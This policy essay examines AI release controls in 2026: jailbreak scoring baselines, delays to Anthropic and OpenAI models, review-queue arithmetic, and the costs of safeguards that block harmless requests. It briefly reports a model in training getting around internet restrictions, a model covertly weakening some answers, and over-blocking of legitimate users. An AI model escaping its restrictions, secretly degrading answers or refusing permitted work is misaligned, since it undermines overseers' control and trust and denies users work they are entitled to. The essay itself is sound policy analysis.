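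The main objection to this measure is that every release changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a regulator allows any model whose jailbreaks add at most 10% to what attackers can already do. Eight releases in a row could each add 10% and pass, leaving attackers with more than twice the ability they started with. After 24 such releases, they would have nearly ten times their original ability.

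Hacking ability seems to have grown in steps like this. Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified in June that the latest models' abilities followed long-term trends and did not reflect a sudden jump. Yet Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a hacking benchmark, and Anthropic had considered it too dangerous for the public.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi makes the same complaint about biology, where Anthropic had again found that its new model fell short of the next threshold. He agreed with that decision but wrote that "the frog continues to boil", and doubted that Anthropic's method would catch the important step in advance. One result he quotes suggests a partial remedy. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Because each estimate uses work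 done without the model as its baseline, the growth from one release to the next is easy to see.

The size of a step also depends on what testers measure, so a regulator could reasonably call the same release a small step or a large one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, an increase of about a tenth. But a Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox. Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos found.

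The baseline can also rise without any American company releasing anything. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos in 56. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter regulation, so an independent test would be better evidence. But if the figures are right, a jailbreak that would have scored very high in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, might now score much lower because attackers can download a model nearly as good.

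Defenders of the measure can reply that this result is correct, because blocking an American model would then take little away from attackers, who would use the Chinese one. A regulator could instead fix the baseline, for example at the tools available in January 2026, so that small increases in capability would add up. But every new model would eventually exceed the limit, including models that helped attackers no more than one they could download for free. That would bring about the halt that Anthropic predicted, at least for models with known jailbreaks.

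A rising baseline also doesn't always mean rising risk, because defenders improve too. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Mozilla engineer similarly said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Firefox has expert staff and early access to the models, which a hospital running old software lacks. Kapoor and colleagues' method covers existing defences as well as existing tools, and the jailbreak criteria would be better if they did the same.

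It is also unclear whether the baseline includes what other models can do once jailbroken. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum counts black-market services and AI models with fewer safeguards. FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some frontier models are cheap to jailbreak. If the baseline includes what those models can do, one company's weak safeguards make jailbreaks of every other company's models look less serious. Some developers' frameworks similarly let them relax their safeguards when a rival does. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the developers with the weakest safeguards to improve them before counting their models in the baseline.

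The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and version 1.0 of the jailbreak framework still uses a moving one. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding whether one jailbreak justifies a recall, because a recall achieves little if attackers have an equal alternative. But it is a poor way to track total danger, so regulators also need fixed thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which describes what a model can do regardless of other models' abilities.

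### Who should do the scoring

Developers now do most of the scoring. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. Anthropic disputed that this was a real jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging a claim against its own product.

Testers outside the companies find this frustrating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that developers listen to his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe its findings are, set the timetable for repairs alone and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so a researcher without such connections probably has less influence.

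Moving the framework to an industry body would reduce AI companies' influence over it but not remove it. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility, and would prefer an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, whose founding members include Resilient Cyber's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

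Capability gain is the factor that most needs an outside assessor. Measuring it means testing competitors' models, and a developer accused of releasing something dangerous has an interest in finding that those models are just as capable. Government testers could do this work, and they may know of attackers' tools that companies have never seen. But the Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget and communicates informally with the White House. An independent laboratory with access to every major model might be more trustworthy, provided the company under review didn't choose or pay it. The developer could still supply evidence on how the jailbreak works and who has used it, since it holds the logs.

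An assessor can score a jailbreak at 8, but whether that score justifies taking a model away from its users depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Elected officials or a regulator answerable to them should set the cut-off, preferably before anyone knows which company's model it will affect.

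## How long release controls have delayed models

Even a model that meets the cut-off for public release is delayed while the decision is made. The table lists the main delays of 2026 that companies announced or reporters documented.

| Model | Start of the delay | Public release | Length | Cause | Imposed or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Early April | 9 June | About 9 weeks | Anthropic's concern about hacking | Chosen |
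| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days | Export controls after Amazon's report | Imposed |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | Government request for a limited preview | Requested, and OpenAI complied |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | From 3 September | 27 days | Possible Critical hacking ability | Chosen, under OpenAI's own framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Originally October, then no date | Open-ended | Unauthorised actions and less honesty with users | Chosen |
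| Newer Anthropic models, unnamed | Announced 30 November | No date | Open-ended | Misuse detection below the standard Anthropic wants | Chosen |

The 19-day figure for Fable 5 is the most reliable because the model was already on sale, and customers would have kept using it without the order. The same order kept Mythos 5 from approved American organisations for 14 days, until 26 June, and from other partners for longer. Quartz reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American organisations.

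The GPT-5.6 figure is nearly as good, because Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the intervention as a request, but OpenAI would have launched sooner without it, so for measuring delay this case belongs with the imposed ones.

The 27-day figure for GPT-6 Astra is much less certain. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell when the model would have come out if it had been worse at hacking. The company says it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but not by how much. Some of the 27 days probably went on preparation that Astra needed anyway. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training after the Hugging Face incident in July. The count starts on 7 August,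 so it may miss part of that pause.

Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. That depends on what counts as slowing, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for the same reason four months earlier.

The start of the Mythos delay is uncertain. The delay lasted about nine weeks if counted from the announcement in early April. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, or about four months. Amodei reportedly thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Fable 5 was also a newer model than Mythos Preview, with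 heavier safeguards, so the nine weeks measure how long the public waited for a model of that class, not how long a finished product sat unchanged.

The lengths of the last two delays are unknown. Beaumont (2026) called the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while other reporters wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model. If OpenAI never releases it, the company's own release control will have halted the model, although customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

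Anthropic's hold is even harder to measure. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". But customers were still getting new models, since the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before he disclosed the hold.

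All of these cases come from two companies in one year, so an average would mean little. The two delays that the government caused were the shortest of the four that have ended, but that doesn't show that government control is quicker, because officials intervened when both models were ready for customers, while the delays that companies chose include time spent building safeguards. The table also leaves out any model that a developer quietly held back or decided not to build because it expected trouble.

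### Pauses in training

News stories often cover OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 together with these delays, but a training pause stops a developer from making its next model, while a release control keeps a finished model from customers. Customers may notice the effect of a training pause only months later, if at all.

The pause OpenAI disclosed on 18 August lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety and alignment researchers got priority in moving their work to the more secure systems, so the pause probably slowed work on new capabilities more than safety work.

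OpenAI did not give most of the affected teams a date for resuming. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The length of such a hold depends on how hard the requirements are to meet, and it becomes a halt if nobody can meet them.

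The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop any research job within 35 seconds, compared with about two and a half hours for the September run. A faster and more precise switch should let the company stop one dangerous job without stopping the rest.

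Control Room could also slow research. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models until it recovers. That rule already covers research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research.

Anthropic has also delayed training, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last six weeks or more and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

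Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. But the same post notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay the training. Outsiders still have only the company's statements about how long the delay is and why it will end.

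On 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its model releases, but it did not say by how many days. A company that sells models would normally prefer not to admit this. But after a summer of accidents, OpenAI also had reason to look cautious, so its statement is better evidence that releases slowed than of how much they slowed.

### How long developers test models

Developers would test their models even if no rule required it, so release controls are not responsible for all the time spent on testing. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from several months. Some testers of a model called o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers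 found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Developers and officials spent longer on some of the 2026 models. Four private firms spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and concluded 25 days later that it was. But the UK AI Security Institute had only about two days to extend its first attack on Fable 5 before the launch. These figures cover different kinds of work, so they don't show a general return to the long testing periods of 2023.

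A review can take much longer than the delay it causes. The government's review of GPT-5.6 took around six weeks but delayed public release by only 13 days, probably because much of it overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations. A regulator could reduce delays by starting early, but early testers examine an unfinished model, and the developer may add abilities or change the safeguards after they have reached their conclusions.

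### Delays compared with the pace of releases

A delay of a few weeks would matter more for a leading AI model than for a car or an aircraft, because leading models don't stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It found that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept its position for 49 days.

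The Fable 5 suspension lasted 39% of that time, and the GPT-5.6 delay lasted 27%. A full 30-day review would take 61%. The 90 days in the White House's draft order of May 2026 would take almost twice that time. If only one developer had to wait that long, a rival would often overtake its model before customers could use it.

If every developer delayed its releases by 30 days, the models would come out in the same order and each developer would lead for as long as before. Uneven delays therefore do more competitive harm than equal ones of the same length. In June, Anthropic lost 19 days while its rivals kept selling their existing models, although OpenAI then had to hold back its next one. A rule that applied equally to American companies would still favour developers abroad. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks American companies usually trail one another by a few months at most, and that their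 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

A delay of the same length can also hold back more progress than it used to. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. Each delay therefore hurts the developer more, but an unreviewed model may also go further beyond what is already understood.

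So far the delays have not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing models regularly. OpenAI began rolling out Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 reached the public. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 in November. Both companies might have released more without the controls.

### When a delay becomes a halt

A fixed review period delays every release but doesn't by itself make releases less frequent. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 50 days and each one then waits 30 days for review. Models finished on days 0, 50 and 100 come out on days 30, 80 and 130, which are still 50 days apart.

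This result holds only if the developer keeps working on its next model during the review. If it had to wait for approval before starting, the gap between releases would grow from 50 days to 80, and it would release between four and five models a year instead of about seven. A small company could have to wait if it needed revenue from one model to pay for the next.

Reviewers must also keep up with submissions. If they can examine k models at once and each review takes T days, they can complete at most 365k/T reviews a year. Examining two models at once for 30 days each, they could complete about 24. If developers submit 30 models a year, about six will still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the queue will keep growing. The table assumes that submissions arrive at an even rate. The figure of two reviews at once is illustrative, because the government has not published its capacity.

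| Reviews at once | Days per review | Reviews completed a year | Queue after a year of 30 submissions | Wait before a new review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 49 | None | None |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | About 6 models | About 85 days |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | None | None |
| 2 | 90 | 8 | About 22 models | About 2.7 years |

In the second row, the wait grows by another 85 days every year, although each review still takes only 30 days. One more review team would remove the queue. In the last row, a developer that submitted a model at the end of the first year would wait so long that the system would effectively halt most new models. The executive order's cut from 90 days to 30 therefore shortened each company's own wait and also tripled the number of models that the same staff could review.

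Thirty submissions a year is plausible. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited six releases in three months, which amounts to 24 a year, almost exactly the number that could be handled by running two 30-day reviews at a time. But developers don't space their launches evenly. If four models arrived in the same week, two would have to wait 30 days for their reviews to begin and would come out after 60.

Such a queue would not grow forever, because developers would withdraw models that became outdated while waiting and submit their successors. Customers would then see fewer releases, with larger jumps in ability between them. That could make the reviewers' job harder, since they would have less experience with models slightly weaker than the one they were reviewing.

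The calculation so far assumes that every model passes. If each review has a probability q of ending in approval, a model needs 1/q reviews on average. With 30-day reviews and a pass rate of one half, the average model spends 60 days under review, and the same staff can clear only half as many models. The average rises to 300 days at a pass rate of one in 10 and to 3,000 days, or more than eight years, at one in 100. If no model can pass, review continues indefinitely.

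Developers would normally fix whatever a failed review uncovered, so their chances of passing should improve each time. But fixes don't help much if the rule forbids every jailbreak, because testers who look again will probably find a different one. A strict standard can therefore halt releases even when there are plenty of reviewers, and a shortage of reviewers can nearly halt them even under a lenient standard.

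If a model is recalled repeatedly, with u days of availability between recalls that each last r days, customers can use it for a share u/(u + r) of the time. With six weeks between recalls and each recall lasting 19 days, as Fable 5's did, that share would be 69%. If developers could repair a jailbreak and get permission to restore access within three days, it would be 93%. Many businesses could tolerate 93% more easily than 69%, but neither would suit a hospital or bank that relied on a single model.

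### Compulsory approval in China

American developers have never worked under a general law that requires approval before release, so evidence about compulsory approval must come from other countries and industries. China has the largest compulsory approval system for AI. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies apply through local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

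The regulator reports that it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It registered about 20 services a month in 2024. Running only two 30-day reviews at a time, it would have completed about 24 in the whole year. An application that merely uses an already registered model can go through a simpler local procedure, so officials don't have to review the same model repeatedly.

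The regulator does not publish how long applications take. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later. The registration system did not exist for most of that period, so the gap is weak evidence of how long later applicants waited. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear. The company adjusted the model partly by guesswork and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

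China's technical standard allows models some errors. Under the version published in February 2024, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything. Excessive refusals also worry American developers.

The Chinese system shows that a government can require approval and still let hundreds of AI services reach the public. But it is a poor guide to how long a review of hacking ability would take, because officials largely check for politically unacceptable content and many of the registered services are far less capable than a frontier model. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a Chinese company can publish a model's weights for foreign users without waiting for its chatbot to be registered.

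### Delayed launches in Europe

European launches are useful evidence because a product's release date elsewhere shows roughly when Europeans might otherwise have got it. Google began letting American and British users into its Bard chatbot on 21 March 2023 but did not open it to the European Union until 13 July, 114 days later. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about the planned launch. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States on 9 December 2024 and in the EU on 28 February 2025, 81 days later, though regulation's role in this delay is less clear.

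The closest parallel to the Fable 5 suspension is the four-week suspension of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after giving users more information and more control over their data. In both cases, a regulator acted suddenly against a product already in use, and the company made specific changes to bring it back.

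None of these cases involved a test of dangerous abilities, and all came before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. Europe was also only one market among many, and a company may accept a longer delay there than at home because it can earn money elsewhere in the meantime.

### Medicines and nuclear reactors

Drug approval in the United States shows that slow review can coexist with a steady supply of new products. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, even though clinical trials take years and the agency then aims to complete a standard review within 10 months after a 60-day initial check. Patents can protect a drug's sales for years after approval, but a frontier model might be overtaken several times during a review that long.

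Drug approvals also sped up after Congress allowed the FDA, in 1992, to charge companies fees and use the money to hire more staff. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. Other changes at the FDA may have contributed, but the result fits the queue calculation. The fees also made the FDA partly dependent on the companies it regulates, a criticism that would also apply to an AI testing centre funded the same way.

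People who fear a halt usually have nuclear power in mind. US regulators authorised no new commercial reactors between 1978 and 2012, when they licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, almost four years after the company applied. The two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, so they took much longer to build than to license. Licensing rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but utilities had other reasons to stop ordering them, including weaker growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline regulation caused.

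## What restricted access costs and what it gains

The length of a delay is a poor measure of its harm, because the same 30-day delay can harm one group greatly and another hardly at all. Some harm also continues after release, because developers often make a dangerous model safe enough to sell by blocking some of its capabilities.

### Users whose harmless requests are blocked

According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those requests were dangerous, so the figure isn't an error rate. The average also covers users with very different needs. VKTR reported that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for now, so a chemist might be blocked several times a day while a novelist might never be blocked.

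Most of the blocked requests were probably harmless, and Anthropic intended this. It blocks ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones, including requests to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender. Ordinary users also get more refusals because of the safety margin that keeps a minor jailbreak from reaching anything dangerous.

Real misuse is presumably rare, so the great majority of people affected are innocent. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves attempted misuse, the classifiers catch every attempt, and 5% of sessions fall back. Then 49 of every 50 sessions that fall back are harmless.

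The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report made this worse for programmers, but the company did not say by how much, so outsiders can't weigh that against the benefit. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, the benefit was small.

At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it caused an outcry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised within about a day and made the limits visible. Hidden limits can do more damage than their frequency suggests, because a user who knows that some answers are secretly worse has reason to doubt all of them. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined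 Anthropic, liked the model but called its visible safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic loosened its safeguards within three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports company figures showing that Fable 5.1 intervenes 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, makes roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Anthropic's figures suggest that much of the original blocking resulted from launching early with cautious settings, though they don't show how many harmless requests Fable 5.1 still blocks.

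### Customers who store data or build products

Fable 5's 30-day data retention was mandatory for all traffic, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. This included business customers' data, although *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic would not train models on it. A law firm or hospital that has promised not to leave confidential records with a supplier may still be unable to accept this. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called the policy "onerous" and listed it among the complaints that a later, cheaper model, Claude Opus 5, addressed. In September Anthropic offered businesses new protections that it says are equivalent to keeping no data, while still letting it police misuse.

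The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June probably did little damage to businesses. Forrester pointed out that the model had been out for only three days, so most companies had tested it but not yet built it into their products. A recall six months after launch could be much worse. It could also affect companies that never bought the model, if their software suppliers had built on it. Switching models takes engineering work, since models behave differently and a product designed around one may not work properly with another.

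### Users outside the United States

The June order showed foreign users that an American official they had no vote in choosing could take away a product they had paid for. Anthropic's partners abroad also waited longer than approved American organisations to get Mythos 5 back. This matters for security as well as business, because Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

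Forrester advised American companies against simply switching to a European or Chinese model, which would be subject to another government and its export rules. But it recommended considering foreign providers as backups and running some models locally. A foreign company could follow the same advice, but the backup might be less capable, and many companies lack the hardware to run a model locally.

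Checking nationality would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. But Forrester noted that developers would then have to collect citizenship details from subscribers and the employees of business customers. Even people who never lost access would lose some privacy.

### Defenders who wait for better tools

How much cyber defenders lose by waiting depends on what they can already do with the models on sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that businesses had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic also ran a programme that let verified security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. A hospital security team that could not get Mythos could therefore still do plenty of useful work with other models.

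The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos, the restricted model, finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, defenders lost little by waiting, but keeping Mythos from attackers also achieved little. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Both could be true if Mythos's main advantage is in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In that case, the restriction withheld more from attackers than from defenders.

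### Developers who lose ground

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company gave no figure, and it had an interest in stressing the cost because it was using it to argue for common standards. The claim is still plausible, because the leading model usually keeps its position for only a few weeks.

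Revenue figures don't show what the June order cost Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites a Wall Street Journal report, from before the order, that the company was on track for $10.9 billion in the quarter ending in June. That is about $120 million a day, or $2.3 billion over the 19 days of the suspension. Nearly all of it would have come from models that stayed on sale, so the direct loss was probably a small part of that sum. The quarter's actual revenue wouldn't show the loss either, because prices, demand and rival products were changing at the same time.

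### Flaws found and fixed through Project Glasswing

The main argument for giving defenders a model first is that they can repair software before attackers get the same help. Project Glasswing has produced the most evidence on whether they do. By 22 May, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

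The record for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, is much weaker. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in this software. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
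| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched just under 100 flaws every 30 days and received about 640 new reports. At that pace of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. Reports are arriving much faster than repairs, although the true backlog is smaller than it looks because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

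Checking and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 94% of those as real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they had no time to write the patches. According to Anthropic's figures from May, a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and users then have to install the patch.

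Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, thinks the programme has achieved even less. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against the dashboard's 629. Two months earlier, he had counted 202 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He says Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap between the ledger and the dashboard. But the ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, so other people are often finding the same flaws.

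Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he attributes to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the programme was supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers used them, so the number could be low either because the programme succeeded or because it found flaws nobody wanted to exploit.

Early access can also create work for people who didn't ask for a new model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity says these reports came through a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves checking to maintainers, which may be why they were much less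 accurate than those reviewed by outside firms.

Early access has therefore helped most where an organisation owns its code and employs people to fix it. Volunteer-run projects need money and staff at least as much as early access.

### Better safeguards and outside tests

Developers can also use a delay to make the model itself safer. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5 with far stronger safeguards. Holding Mythos back gave the company time to build them, although it might have worked faster if it had planned an earlier launch.

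OpenAI used its August training pause to strengthen its research environments and test them for weaknesses, but in September a model still got around the company's internet restrictions. Time spent on safety work doesn't guarantee success, but OpenAI's controls would have been weaker without the pause.

A limited preview can reveal excessive blocking as well as weak safeguards. OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether legitimate users could still do normal work, so that it could reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. About 20 selected companies are a small sample, and they would probably not include a student or hospital administrator whose unusual but harmless request triggers a classifier.

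Outside testers made a clearer contribution. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed OpenAI specific weaknesses to fix before launch. Testers need early access to do this, but giving it to them doesn't require delaying the release for other customers. A delay helps only if the tests would be unfinished by the planned release or the developer needs time to act on the results.

### How long a head start lasts

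Once attackers can download an open-weight model as capable as a restricted one, they no longer need to get past the restricted model's safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. A 30-day hold covers about a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. The 90-day review in the White House's May draft would have covered about three quarters of a four-month lead.

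The hold provides only part of the protection. Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0, gives it to defenders at once, releases a guarded version to the public on day 30, and an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 120. For the first 30 days, attackers can't use the model unless they steal it or get into an approved organisation. For the next 90, they have to jailbreak it. From day 120 they can use the open-weight model, and defenders are safer only to the extent that they have repaired their software.

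This timeline assumes that open-weight developers make progress on their own. If they partly copy the new model by training on its answers, delaying public release could delay them too, and the hold would gain more than 30 days. Anthropic made Fable 5 block attempts to extract its behaviour for training rival systems, according to CMOtech UK. Nobody has published a measurement of how much such copying shortens the lag.

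These numbers may mean that a 30-day hold is too short to matter. In 30 days at the recent pace, open-source maintainers would patch about 100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, out of more than 4,000 still waiting. The software industry normally allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and organisations that install updates slowly would still be exposed after that. The hold would delay every customer for a month without changing much by the time an open-weight model arrived.

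The opposite reading is that defenders gain most in the first weeks. On its first pass through a program, a new model finds the easiest of the flaws that earlier models missed, and later passes find fewer. Mozilla's 271 fixes came from early testing. Patching a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, so a well-staffed company can find and repair many of them within 30 days. It can start with the software that would do the most damage if it failed.

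Each reading is right about some defenders. A browser maker or a large bank can do a lot in a month, while a volunteer project or a hospital with old equipment may do almost nothing. Extending the hold to 90 days would help the slower group somewhat, but at the recent pace maintainers would patch only about 300 of the reported flaws in that time. All the other drawbacks of the hold would triple. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably help the slower group more.

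The lag also affects how long a developer should keep blocking requests after release. Blocking harms wrongly refused users every day it continues, but its benefit shrinks as attackers get alternatives. If open-weight models can soon search for vulnerabilities equally well, letting every user run these searches, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, helps defenders a good deal but attackers only a little.

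### Costs of any release gate and costs of a sudden one

A published test with several weeks' notice would not remove all these drawbacks. Any rule that keeps a finished model from the public makes some defenders wait and delays the developer's revenue. If the rule doesn't bind rivals, it also lets them catch up. Any rule that requires safeguards before release will lead to some wrongly blocked requests, though the number depends on how strict the rule is and how clearly officials explain it.

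The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 was an avoidable result of restricting access. With two weeks' notice, Anthropic might have arranged licences for its foreign staff and partners or found a way to keep serving Americans, and customers could have moved their work to another model. Foreign users would still have lost access, because the order singled them out, but a rule based on the model's safeguards could have treated them the same as Americans.

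The order also took Mythos 5 away from approved American defenders for 14 days, more than a tenth of a four-month lead. A hold is supposed to give defenders time with the model before attackers get it. Commerce later exempted trusted partners, and it could have avoided most of that loss by doing so from the start.

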